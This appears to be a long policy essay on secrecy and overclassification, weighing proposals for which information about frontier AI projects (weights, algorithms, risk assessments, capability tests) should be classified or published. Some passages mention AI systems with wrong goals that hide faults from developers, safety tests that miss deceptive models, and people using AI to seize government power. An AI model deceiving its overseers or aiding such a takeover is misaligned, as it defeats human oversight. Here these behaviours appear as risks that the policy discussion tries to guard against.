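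This is a fair warning to critics, and it applies to the collections of silly secrets they often rely on. But outsiders cannot distinguish damage that officials must not describe from damage that never happened. The National Security Agency once refused to release a record of the classified information that officials had approved for disclosure to the media. According to FAS's *Report on Disclosures to the Media is Classified*, the agency said that releasing the record could cause "exceptionally grave damage". The agency may have had a good reason, since the record could have confirmed which press stories were accurate, but outsiders could not judge whether it did.

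The secret evidence may also be less conclusive than it sounds. Bruce, in *Is the Classified Information Paradigm Beyond Repair?* (2014), conceded that "we are not even close to having a solid or comprehensive understanding" of the problem's scale. He predicted that fuller knowledge would make the problem look worse. That may be right, but officials also lack the evidence needed to settle the argument.

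Some people with access to the secrets have agreed with the critics of secrecy, which counts against the argument that critics are wrong because they lack clearances. John Deutch, a former CIA director, signed the Moynihan Commission's report. Moynihan also quoted Senator John Kerry, whose committee on missing prisoners of war had reviewed thousands of classified documents. Kerry thought that at most a couple of hundred pages were still important to keep secret. Many of those papers were decades old, so his estimate is a poor guide to how much new material deserves protection.

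Bruce's cases are an equally poor guide to planned publication. They involve leaks about intelligence sources and methods, which reach the press without anyone first removing the dangerous parts. They give an AI project good reason to fear a disgruntled employee with a copy of its security plans, but they aren't evidence that publishing a carefully reviewed risk assessment would do similar damage.

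### Why Aschenbrenner would protect algorithms first

The best-known argument for much tighter secrecy about frontier AI comes from "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Situational Awareness, the essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expected American companies, perhaps by 2027, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He wanted to protect the weights of such a model, but he thought protection was needed sooner for its algorithmic secrets, the technical discoveries that let a developer train a better model with the same computing power.

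Aschenbrenner reasoned that a thief who stole the weights of GPT-4, then a leading model, would soon have had an outdated model, while an algorithmic discovery made in 2024 could improve every model trained afterwards. He estimated that such discoveries were raising the efficiency of training by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, which compounds to tenfold over two years and a hundredfold over four. He thought that US controls on chip exports had perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories. A rival who stole one year's algorithmic progress could therefore cancel out the effect of the controls.

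He also thought that these secrets could be protected. Trading firms keep their methods secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation, and perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need the full details of any one breakthrough. He argued that the resulting lead would also help with safety. A country one or two years ahead could stop to fix a dangerous model, but one only a month or two ahead would feel it had to keep going.

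Aschenbrenner's historical example is a measurement from 1940. The physicist Enrico Fermi had found that graphite could slow neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. Aschenbrenner says that the Germans, with no published result to correct the error, turned to heavy water and never recovered. Even if secrecy mattered as much as he says, the secret was a technical measurement, so the story does little to support secrecy about policy.

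Aschenbrenner forecast that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders can't easily check the forecast because a successful theft may never become public. Independent discovery is a harder problem for his argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek combined three fairly simple techniques that reportedly made training its V3 model more than ten times as efficient, then published them. A secret algorithm is an advantage only until someone else discovers it, which could take years or a few months.

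Aschenbrenner wants to protect weights and algorithms. His chapter doesn't ask anyone to hide risk assessments, but his security measures could still have that effect. He would have every researcher work in a SCIF, a sealed facility for handling highly classified material, under strict limits on what colleagues may tell one another. Safety researchers would therefore write their findings inside a classified building. Sella Nevo, whose RAND report Aschenbrenner recommends, told AI Frontiers that a whole organisation would not need to work in a SCIF. The two men are partly talking about different things. A laboratory can keep its weights on a few secure machines, but its researchers know the algorithms. How far secrecy spreads may therefore depend a good deal on whether a project tries to protect algorithms as well as weights.

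### What Gladstone AI would protect

Harris and Harris (2025) go further in *America's Superintelligence Project*, proposing to protect weights, code, training methods and the weak points of data centres. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which advises on AI and national security. They interviewed more than 100 specialists about how the US government might back a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than people at every task. They also worry that local government records and Freedom of Information Act requests could expose details of the project's sites.

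They go further than Aschenbrenner, writing that information relevant to major decisions about the project's direction must be "closely held to prevent damaging leaks". This secrecy would cover many of the decisions about risk that the public might most want to see.

In return, they propose substantial oversight inside the project. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI would each have to approve any major decision, such as starting a training run likely to produce a weapon. A full-time ombudsman with technical expertise would assess whether the project was losing control of its models, have some authority over development, and report directly to the project's leaders. Overseers would talk to researchers directly. Researchers would have a duty to report problems and would be legally protected when they contradicted their managers. The project would need a way to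 halt development if security, control or oversight failed.

Harris and Harris want these checks from the start because they think nobody could undo an excessive concentration of power later. This is the irreversibility argument again, but here it supports oversight. They also want the United States to commit publicly to democratic accountability and to "as much transparency and oversight as we can", partly because allies would trust an accountable American project more than a Chinese one. They don't say how much transparency would remain once only a few people knew of the project's major decisions. Their ombudsman might catch an error the leaders missed, but if the leaders ignored the warning, the public would probably never hear of it.

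Harris and Harris also write that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated American laboratories, and suggest that China may at times know more about OpenAI's advances than the US government does. These claims rest largely on anonymous interviews, so readers can't check them. If they are true, classifying a document may keep it from Congress and the public while a foreign spy reads it anyway. Harris and Harris reply that past theft is a bad reason to let future discoveries leak, and that security must therefore come first. But then the case for classifying a document is weakest where a project's security is poorest.

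### What a rival could learn from a publication

Suppose a laboratory announces that its newest model broke into 40 of 50 simulated company networks, up from five for the previous model. A rival learns that such a model is possible and may invest more in building one, and a thief learns which weights are worth stealing, but neither learns how to reproduce the result. Companies also learn that they need better defences, and Congress learns that the laboratory has built something dangerous.

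Publishing the training method would help the rival much more. The researchers Harris and Harris interviewed generally believed that a single insight could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. In the report's hypothetical example, such an insight cuts the cost of building a model from $10 billion to $1 billion. The public would gain little from these details, so the laboratory has a strong case for publishing its test score and keeping the method secret.

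A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about a flaw that, in his judgement, would have let any employee copy model weights without detection. He said the company had recorded the flaw but left it unrepaired for months. Publishing the details would have shown thieves how to exploit it, but keeping the whole matter secret removed one source of pressure to repair it. The company could have told the public that it had a serious unrepaired flaw without saying where it was. Even this might have encouraged thieves to look for it, so it would have been reasonable to delay the disclosure briefly to allow for repairs.

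Harris and Harris also tell readers how serious a danger is while withholding the technical details. They report that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months, and that the cheapest versions would be easy to block. They redact the method and the component involved, and randomise the length of their redactions so that readers cannot guess the missing words. But their redactions go beyond technical detail to cover parts of their proposed strategy, including the purpose of some of the project's intended capabilities.

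### When risk decisions themselves need secrecy

Most of these arguments justify keeping a risk decision secret only when the document contains removable technical detail. The best argument for keeping the decisions themselves secret is about timing. Some of the national security professionals in the Gladstone report thought that China might wait until an American laboratory was visibly close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, and then sabotage the laboratory's work. China could take an announcement that a model had crossed a danger threshold as the signal to act. Removing the technical detail would not help, because the dangerous information is the decision and its date.

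This argument supports a delay better than it supports permanent secrecy, because the announcement stops being useful to a saboteur once the vulnerable work is finished or the laboratory has secured it. But the delay could cover the period when outsiders might have changed the decision, and then both publication and secrecy risk irreversible harm. Showing the decision to members of Congress with clearances would reduce this conflict, though they could not ask independent researchers to check the reasoning.

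The timing argument also doesn't apply to a project's decision-making rules. Before it had a model worth stealing, a project could publish its danger thresholds, the list of people who must approve a training run, and the conditions for stopping one. A rival would learn something about the project's priorities but not when the project had crossed a threshold.

Even a finding that does help a rival may be worth publishing if it helps both sides avoid a shared danger. Harris and Harris consider the possibility that China builds superintelligence first and loses control of it, which would threaten Americans too. Suppose an American laboratory discovers that a common safety test fails to detect models that deceive their developers. Publishing this might save a Chinese laboratory months of work, but it might also stop that laboratory from trusting a dangerous model. An official who counted all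 help to a rival as damage would classify the discovery and leave both countries less safe.

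## The case for secret weights and public risk decisions

A project could guard its weights closely and still tell the public what its models can do, how dangerous it thinks they are and what it has decided to do about them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this kind of division in AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. The group also wrote AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo uses AGI to mean a system at least as good as the best humans at every intellectual task, and he thinks there is a good chance that someone will train one before 2030.

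### What Kokotajlo expects by default

Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer while they use the system to automate their research and build stronger systems. They would fear a public backlash and competitors racing to catch up, and privately they might fear that someone would shut them down.

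A few dozen people would then be responsible for making the system trustworthy and for judging whether they had succeeded. An equally small group of company leaders and executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the company would tell the president about the project even if its leaders had bad intentions. A president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who already knew about it would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to consult outside experts, since any of them might leak the secret.

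This group would have to decide whether the AI should always obey its official instructions or defy corrupt ones, and which side it should take in a conflict between the company and the government. The group might also have to decide whether to spend time and money redesigning a system that already seemed to behave well so that people could monitor its thoughts.

Kokotajlo mainly fears that the group would build a system with the wrong goals and believe it was safe. Some faults would lead an AI to stop its developers from noticing them, and in a very capable system one such fault could be catastrophic. He thinks his proposals would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. He doesn't derive the range, but going from 50 reviewers to the 10,000 outside researchers he wants to admit would be a 200-fold increase. Many of the outsiders would know less about the model and spend less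 time on it, so the real gain would be smaller.

He also worries about what the group would do with a system that worked. They could use it to take over the government, or they might ask it how to avoid standing trial for reckless decisions they made along the way.

Secrecy might be worth these dangers if it kept rivals uninformed, but Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Publishing a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe, would therefore mostly give China information that its spies already had or that would not speed up its work. This is consistent with protecting the weights, because a spy can report a new capability in one sentence but must steal terabytes of data to copy a model. Still, spies' reports can be incomplete or wrong, and an official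 announcement would remove a rival's doubts.

### The compromise

Kokotajlo used to think that openness was bad for humanity because announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, and someone who cut corners on safety would win. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless. He also says that he took concentrated power too lightly because he assumed it was enough for good people to reach AGI first. And he says that he pictured openness too simply, with published weights at one extreme and near-total secrecy at the other.

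Under his compromise, the public would know what the latest systems can do and could watch and criticise the people making the hard decisions. Scientists could study the models and challenge the safety case, but terrorists would not get the weights.

To bring this about, chief executives would first promise not to train AGI in secret. Once their models reached an agreed score on certain tests, companies would publish their best internal results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. They would also publish a safety case, keep it current, invite comment and let employees criticise it publicly without asking permission. He also recommends the proposals in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), which he wrote with the policy analyst Dean Ball after California's governor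 vetoed a bill to regulate AI. He is less confident in any particular set of policies than in the general argument, which is a forecast and isn't based on measurements of how secret projects perform.

### What readers objected to

Commenters on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* found several weak points. One argued that even if the weights stayed safe, test results, outside access and talkative employees would reveal a lot. Other companies would learn which line of research had worked, raise money more easily, and train their own models on the exposed model's answers. The claim that rivals will know anyway is weaker for American companies, which probably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project.

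Another reader replied that this explains why no company would disclose alone, but a rule would bind them all. For this reader, the main issue would then be whether companies spend more on safety when their competitors are further behind. The reader also suspected that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is happening, but that everyone else can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it. The first reader agreed that transparency would probably increase spending on safety, but worried that careful companies would teach reckless ones. They put the chance that public pressure would harm safety spending at between 2 and 20 per cent.

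The two nearly agreed about misuse. With only 10,000 researchers, each making limited use of a model, automatic filters could screen requests and people could audit about one transcript in a thousand.

A third commenter doubted that disclosure would stop power from concentrating. The commenter argued that whoever sets a superintelligent system's goals holds the power, and that a president who understood this could take control of the project. Kokotajlo's essay concedes part of the point: the same small group would still make the decisions, though after hearing from more people. Disclosure could give Congress and the courts time to intervene but couldn't force them to.

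Someone else thought progress was too predictable to hide, because everyone knows the next steps are longer tasks, better memory and fewer false statements. If so, keeping capabilities secret protects less than defenders of secrecy hope, but announcing them also adds less than Kokotajlo hopes.

AI Futures Project has since moved well beyond the compromise. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026) is set in a scenario where the United States and China have agreed to slow AI development together. It would publish nearly all AI research immediately, including algorithms and code, and hold back the weights, much of the training data and a little else. Kokotajlo named this "total research transparency" as one of his principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox. To prevent theft of the weights, the plan would cap the data leaving a research site at about one megabyte a second. A thief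 using the whole channel could still take a terabyte in about 12 days, so the cap could only be one layer of defence. A public database would also keep a copy of everything that leaves the site.

The plan estimates that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under this arrangement. The estimate falls to 47 per cent if researchers work inside a security boundary and auditors release redacted reports, and to 14 per cent if researchers can neither leave nor communicate. The plan describes these figures as very rough and notes that they were not made by security experts. It accepts the extra leakage because it treats poor regulation as a greater danger than covert projects, and because the agreement would slow the discovery of new algorithms worth stealing. Without an agreement, the second reason no longer applies, and the case for publishing algorithms is much weaker.

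### Public rules and secret tests

Export controls offer a precedent for publishing a rule while keeping secret how officials apply it. For decades, the US government has published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures that make a product subject to controls, but kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposed a similar split for the government's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Officials would publish their standard of evidence and the kinds of capability that trigger a review, such as automated hacking, but could keep their benchmarks secret.

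De Mooy also wants a maximum length for reviews, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Every review would end in one of five outcomes, from permission to restriction, with written reasons that the developer could appeal. The public would get yearly statistics and prompt notice of any restriction. In her view, classification should protect particular technical findings, "not the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself". If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could cause the framework to lapse. Officials would therefore have something to lose by staying silent, which Goitein and Shapiro found missing from the classification system.

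The comparison with encryption is imperfect. Anyone can count the bits in a key, but whether a model "can hack" depends on the test, and a developer who cannot see the test may not know whether a model meets the threshold. The amount of computation used in training is easier to measure, and several laws and bills have used it. But De Mooy notes that developers can stay just under a limit, get more from the same computation, or add capabilities later through cheap further training. She would therefore use computation only as a first screen, alongside tests of what models can do. Outsiders could then check whether the government had followed its procedure, but they would have to trust its judgement of the model.

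### Tiers of secrecy and oversight from inside

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, published in War on the Rocks, Arnold (2025) argues that secrecy should depend on how dangerous the model is. Arnold is a political scientist who has written extensively about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, but he thinks transparency can't protect AI laboratories from Chinese espionage. He proposes three tiers. Developers of low-risk models would face no regulation and disclose very little. Developers of intermediate models would have to undergo safety evaluations and meet transparency requirements, while the state would enforce secrecy for the models' weights and for new algorithms and architectures. For the most dangerous models, a new classification system would treat the models and the methods of building them as state secrets, and staff would need security clearances.

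Arnold's middle tier is close to Kokotajlo's compromise. Arnold doesn't say whether the transparency requirements would still apply in the top tier, where the public has the most at stake. A loosely worded classification guide could cover test results too, so the top tier would need a separate rule requiring officials to publish their findings about risk.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run directly by the US government. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to block training runs and the internal use of new models. Before each major stage, staff would have to present a safety case, and they could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. Staff who disagreed could take their objections to an independent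 panel and use a representative to remain anonymous.

Most of this oversight happens inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the law on inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, as a route to disclosure. The law requires the defence secretary to send their findings to Congress twice a year and to publish them within 60 days, except for anything that would threaten national security. She suggests a special inspector general with AI expertise. She would also place research on verifying international agreements outside the core project, with lighter clearances, because it is less sensitive. This is a practical way to limit the spread of secrecy, since people who never handle the project's secrets have less reason to classify what they write.

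She admits there is no "bright line" between technical safety and strategy. The board is supposed to judge only whether a model is safe, but fear of falling behind China could affect how much risk its members accept. Its reasons for a decision may then include intelligence about China, which officials would want to remove before publication.

Private companies could disclose more. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommended in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) that companies publish information about the science of AI progress, how far they have automated their own research, and how they manage the risks. They would legally require disclosure only about risk management and related matters, such as incidents and the documents that set out how a model should behave. Companies might still keep breakthroughs private if foreign companies lack them.

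Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, the public would learn less than this. As Fist and colleagues describe it, a developer would publish its framework for managing risk but send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Commerce Department in confidence. The AI company Anthropic has proposed that developers publish their safety frameworks, along with a summary document for each new model when they deploy it. That could be after the months of internal use that worry Kokotajlo.

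### Where the line could go

These proposals differ mainly on which kinds of information are worth more to a rival than to the public. In the table, a name shows who made the claim, and "inferred" marks an entry based on reasoning alone.

| Layer | What a thief or rival gains from disclosure | What the public loses from secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working model, which speeds up covert projects and makes misuse easier, according to *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* | Inferred: little, if outsiders can still use and test the model |
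| Algorithmic methods | Better models from the same computing power, according to Aschenbrenner | A chance to object to methods that make models harder to monitor, according to *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* |
| Security measures | Inferred: a guide to the weak points | Inferred: pressure to repair known flaws |
| Capability results | Hints about which research works, and help in raising money, according to a reader of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* | Time to prepare for sudden progress, according to Fist and colleagues |
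| Risk assessments and safety cases | Little that would help it go faster, according to AI Futures Project | Many more people looking for mistakes, according to AI Futures Project |
| The system's intended goals | Inferred: very little, apart from clues about how to manipulate the model | A way to detect secret loyalties, according to *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* |
| Release and use decisions | A signal of when to steal or sabotage, according to people Harris and Harris interviewed | The means to predict, understand and challenge decisions, according to De Mooy |

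Everyone in the table who discusses weights would protect them. The case for publishing a system's intended goals is nearly as clear. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents describing how their models should behave, even though they are competitors. A published document doesn't prove that the company trained the model to follow it, so detecting a secret loyalty would also require some access to the training records.

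Writers disagree most about whether to keep algorithms secret. Aschenbrenner and Arnold would keep them secret, Fist and colleagues would withhold only the newest breakthroughs, and AI Futures Project would publish almost all of them under an agreement with China. A project can publish its risk assessments without settling that dispute, provided it can separate the assessments from the algorithms.

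A project can also publish only part of a layer at a time. For example, it can publish a test score without the method behind it, or publish its decision rules well before the date of any training run.

### A risk assessment built on a dangerous technique

Some documents are much harder to divide into public and secret parts because publishing the evidence of danger would be dangerous. In an invented example, a government laboratory tests a model against 60 simulated water treatment plants, and the model breaks into three. The testers then find that after two days of retraining on a certain kind of data, at a cost of $2,000, it breaks into 41. In their risk assessment, they give the recipe, conclude that the standard tests badly understate the danger, and recommend that customers be prevented from retraining the model. The director releases the model on those terms. One tester objects in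 writing to any release.

An unclassified summary could report that the model passed the standard tests but crossed the danger threshold after a modification, and that the tests are therefore unreliable. It could also report that the director released the model with restrictions and that one tester objected. Congress would learn a great deal from this summary, and an attacker would get little practical help. The recipe would stay classified, as would the flaws in the plants' software until its makers had fixed them.

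It is harder to decide whether to publish the cost of the modification. Residents have good reason to want to know that a small criminal gang could afford it, but the gang would learn this too. Even naming the type of modification could lower an attacker's costs. Suppose an attacker can think of 200 ways to modify the model, one of which works, and each costs $2,000 to try. Finding the right one would take about 100 attempts on average and cost roughly $200,000. If the summary mentions retraining, and only 20 of the 200 methods involve it, the average cost falls to about $20,000.

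The laboratory could leave the word "retraining" out of the summary, but it would still have to tell customers that they may not retrain the model. Anyone who read the terms of use could guess what had worried the testers. In this case, the laboratory can't make the decision public without giving away part of the secret technique. It could add unnecessary restrictions to hide the real concern, but that would make the model less useful and mislead the public about the director's reasons.

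Readers of the summary must also take the evidence on trust. An outside expert might suspect that the 41 successes came from unrealistically easy simulations, but could not check without the full assessment. An independent reviewer could help. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. It published its findings with a statement on whether redactions had affected its conclusions. The public could learn from a similar statement about the water-plant assessment whether someone outside the laboratory had seen the recipe and agreed with the director.

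One of METR's evaluators described the limits of this approach in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). The companies could redact information at their discretion, so for months only a tiny group at METR could discuss all the evidence. The evaluators had to show in advance how each question related to the risk, which left little room to discover problems nobody had thought of. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security by asking its owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. When more people could join the discussion, they raised considerations new to the group. This is one participant's account, but it supports Kokotajlo's claim that a small circle of reviewers misses things.

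A rival might even see evidence that the public could not. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that if the United States pauses its project because of an imminent catastrophic risk, it should tell China and ideally provide verifiable evidence of the dangerous capability. If the water-plant recipe had caused the pause, Chinese officials might need to see some of the underlying evidence to believe the American account, while American researchers would still have only the summary.

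The line fails more completely when the decision is whether to use the technique at all. In *AI 2040*, a fictional scenario, researchers see a way to build an AI that keeps learning on the job from small amounts of data. The technique would be hugely valuable but would undermine safety cases that depend on testing a model before release, since the model could pick up new abilities afterwards. People around the world debate in public whether to pursue it, even though the discovery would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. They could hardly discuss the danger without saying that the AI would go on learning, and a covert project could work out where to look from that alone. The characters can accept this partly because China has already agreed to slow down. A government with no such agreement would have a stronger reason to keep the debate secret, and a few dozen people would then have to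 get the answer right on their own.

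## How much is overclassified

People who want less secrecy usually say officials overclassify between 50 and 90 per cent of what they classify. Gary Peters, who chaired the 2023 Senate hearing where Goitein testified, said experts inside and outside the government thought the government could publish that share of all classified material without compromising national security. Goitein gave the same range and attributed it to insiders. At an earlier congressional hearing, another speaker applied the range to material that was "not properly labeled". That is a different claim, because a Top Secret report that should have been Secret is mislabelled but still unfit for release.

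The footnotes to Goitein's written testimony trace the two ends of the range to remarks by two officials, neither of whom had done a count. If the range were accurate, a government AI project that classified documents the way agencies ordinarily do would classify at least one harmless document for every dangerous one.

### The Pentagon official's 50 per cent

On 24 August 2004, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the 9/11 Commission's complaint that overclassification kept agencies from sharing information. The chairman conceded in his opening remarks, *Statement of Rep. Christopher Shays* (2004), that nobody could say with certainty how much the government classified or how much it should declassify. He later asked each witness whether overclassification was closer to a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent problem.

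One witness, a critic of secrecy from outside the government, said he didn't know how much was overclassified. Carol Haave, the deputy under secretary of defence for counterintelligence and security, said she didn't know either. When Shays told her she knew more than most, she said that overclassification was extensive, but that people did it out of caution, especially about military operations, and not to hide anything. Shays took this to mean more than 10 per cent, and when he remarked that she hadn't said how much more, she suggested "50-50".

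Haave cited no survey. She had just explained that officials could properly classify details of a military operation beforehand and release many of them afterwards, so her estimate of half probably includes information that was rightly classified at first but stayed secret too long.

The press made the answer sound firmer. Secrecy News' headline, *Half of All Secrets Are Improperly Classified, Official Says* (2004), left out the bargaining, and The Washington Times (2004) reported her as saying that "at least half" of what the government classifies each year should not be secret. Thomas Blanton directs the National Security Archive, a private group that obtains and publishes declassified records. The following March, he told the same subcommittee that she had "confessed" to overclassification of half the Pentagon's information (Blanton, 2005, *Archive Director Testifies Before Congressional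 Hearing on "Overclassification and Pseudo-classification"*).

William Leonard, then head of ISOO, was the last to answer in 2004. He had more evidence to draw on because he was also executive secretary of the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from several agencies and hear appeals when an agency refuses to declassify something. Leonard said that even when the panel upheld an agency's decision, he personally thought the information was overclassified. He put the share of overclassified information at over 50 per cent, but he was talking about information that might well meet the legal standard even though the drawbacks of keeping it secret outweighed the benefits. He gave no percentage for information whose classification broke the rules, though he said there was a disturbing and growing amount of it.

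Blanton told Congress that Leonard had raised ISOO's official estimate from the 10 per cent given by his predecessor, Steven Garfinkel, to more than 50 per cent. But the two men could both have been right about the same documents, because Garfinkel had estimated how many should never have been classified, while Leonard was weighing the benefits of secrecy against its drawbacks.

A fourth witness, William Crowell, had worked on a study of information sharing that the 9/11 Commission cited. As Blanton summarised his answer, officials were right to classify 80 to 90 per cent of intelligence and technology secrets at first, but as time passed only 10 to 20 per cent still needed protection. At the midpoints of those ranges, 15 per cent of new secrets and 85 per cent of old ones are overclassified. If an archive holds equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 50 per cent. If nine-tenths of its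 secrets are old, the rate is 78 per cent, even though officials are no worse at classifying.

### The White House official's 10 per cent

The 90 per cent figure comes from Rodney McDaniel, a career navy officer who served as executive secretary of President Reagan's National Security Council. The Moynihan Commission quoted him as estimating that only 10 per cent of classification was for "legitimate protection of secrets", citing the 1991 book *Issues of Command and Control*. In the book, McDaniel is speaking to a 1987 seminar about how the council's staff worked, where nobody would expect him to present a study of classified documents.

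McDaniel's job affected what he saw. He told the seminar that at every council meeting he attended, most of the discussion was about how the press would treat a matter and how to win Congress's support. Someone who worked mostly with papers of that kind might reasonably conclude that little of the secrecy was legitimate. An engineer who handled submarine designs might have given a very different estimate.

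McDaniel's wording is also about why officials classify, and an official with a bad motive can still classify something dangerous. Blanton nonetheless converted it into "90% over-classification" in later testimony. He also said that the Moynihan Commission's report gave McDaniel's estimate far more credence than the low ones from inside the system, but the passage in the report sets the high and low estimates side by side and concludes that efforts to quantify unnecessary classification with any precision "may be futile".

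Other officials have offered similar numbers. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said in 2004 that three-quarters of the classified material he had read shouldn't have been classified. Blanton pointed out that this material included some of the government's most recent and sensitive intelligence on terrorism, so Kean's figure doesn't apply only to old files. Kean later told students that "at a minimum 60 percent" should have been public, according to The Tower's *9/11 Commission Chair*. The two figures are compatible, but the difference suggests he was estimating loosely. His commission had also asked for documents about a past attack, which were probably less sensitive than plans for preventing the next one.

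Joan Dempsey, a former deputy director of central intelligence, gave an even higher estimate, saying that 95 per cent of "what we do" should be either unclassified or classified at a much lower level (quoted in Aftergood 2009, *Official*). If most of that 95 per cent belongs at a lower level, the public would gain very little from correcting it.

In 1970 a Pentagon task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz wrote that the government could "profitably" cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps as much as 90 per cent, according to Goitein and Shapiro. In 1985 the staff of two House subcommittees designed a stricter classification system under which roughly nine-tenths of existing secrets would no longer qualify. The task force thought the country would be better off with fewer secrets, and the House staff wanted different rules. Neither claimed that officials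 had broken the existing rules nine times out of ten.

### ISOO's much lower figures

For more than a decade before 1997, ISOO estimated that between 1 and 10 per cent of classified documents were unnecessarily classified. Unlike Haave and McDaniel, its staff had read many documents to check whether they needed to be classified. In 1982 Garfinkel told Congress that about 5 per cent of those they reviewed clearly didn't merit classification. In 1992 ISOO reported on nearly 11,000 documents, judging that 1.5 per cent should not have been classified and that the need was questionable for another 1.7 per cent. Four years later Garfinkel told the Moynihan Commission's staff that the problem was 5 to 10 per cent "at most".

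The Defense Department's inspector general also thought the problem was small. In a May 1995 white paper, the office called the department's classification process "fundamentally sound" and said that needless classification did not explain the size of the department's secret holdings.

These conclusions depend heavily on the rules of the time. Reagan's executive order, in force from 1982 to 1995, directed that information "shall be classified" if it belonged to an eligible category and its release could damage national security. An ISOO reviewer in 1992 who found a paper on a weapons system's logistics had little basis for calling the marking a mistake if somebody could imagine harm from its release. Clinton's 1995 order changed "shall" to "may" and required officials to leave information unclassified if they had significant doubt about the need to classify it. The House staff's nine-tenths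 and ISOO's 1.5 per cent therefore contradict each other less than they appear to, because they come from applying a strict rule and a very permissive one to similar collections of documents.

ISOO's approach also had a weakness that changing the rules would not have fixed. To report a mistake, a reviewer must be willing to say that the agency's experts were wrong about their own subject. In doubtful cases it is easier to leave the marking in place, much as it is easier for the original author to apply one.

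### The 2006 audit

ISOO produced a very different result in 2006. For several years, officials had been removing records from the open shelves of the National Archives, saying they contained classified information. The national archivist, Allen Weinstein, asked ISOO to audit these removals. FAS's *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* reports that 24 per cent of the sampled withdrawals were clearly inappropriate and another 12 per cent were questionable. Leonard said he was disappointed that trained classifiers who had the latest guides got it "clearly right only 64% of the time".

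The audit is better evidence than an official's impression, because someone checked particular decisions against a written standard. But the sample doesn't support the claim by FAS, a science policy group that has long campaigned against needless secrecy, that the audit was in effect a snapshot of classification throughout the government. Every record in the sample was historical and had already been available to the public, so any harm from release might already have happened. Most classified documents are neither old nor previously public.

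The 64 per cent also covers only decisions to withdraw records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials review 10,000 records on the open shelves and remove 1,000. If 240 of the removals are clearly wrong, the audit's error rate is 24 per cent, but those mistakes are only 2.4 per cent of the officials' 10,000 decisions. The second figure would be higher if the officials had also left dangerous records on the shelves, though that mistake is the opposite of overclassification.

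On the other hand, conditions at the archives were unusually favourable to accuracy. The officials had training, current guides and no deadline set by a military operation or a president's meeting. They were also looking for specific records to remove, while an ordinary official often marks a document by habit. Leonard's disappointment was therefore reasonable. If these officials make clear mistakes in about a quarter of their removals, hurried staff elsewhere are unlikely to make them only 1.5 per cent of the time.

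### What happens when someone objects

The appeals panel has ruled for openness in about 60 per cent of its cases, according to Blanton's 2005 testimony. Leonard gave a similar figure at the 2004 hearing but said it included cases where the panel overruled the agency only in part. A case counts even if the panel releases only one paragraph of a 50-page report.

Blanton described the rate as "another marker on the overclassification gauge". But the panel hears few cases, and most concern historical documents. A document reaches the panel only if someone knows it exists, requests it, is refused and appeals. This selection could bias the rate upward or downward.

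Suppose an agency holds 1,000 classified documents, 100 of them wrongly classified. Researchers appeal the classification of 50 that look especially harmless, and 30 of those turn out to be among the 100. A panel that never made a mistake would reverse the agency in 60 per cent of the appeals, although only 10 per cent of the agency's classified documents are wrongly classified.

Another agency also holds 1,000 secret documents but has classified 900 of them wrongly. Researchers ask for everything. Embarrassed by the worst cases, the agency releases 750 documents at once, so only 250 go to appeal, of which 150 are wrongly classified. The same perfect panel again reverses 60 per cent, so the two agencies have the same reversal rate even though the second wrongly classified nine times as many documents.

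The figures for first requests have the same flaw, because they count the release of any part of a record, even just its date and letterhead. Goitein and Shapiro reported in 2011 that when a member of the public asks an agency to review particular records for declassification, the agency releases at least something 92 per cent of the time. They acknowledged that such requests reach only a tiny part of what is classified.

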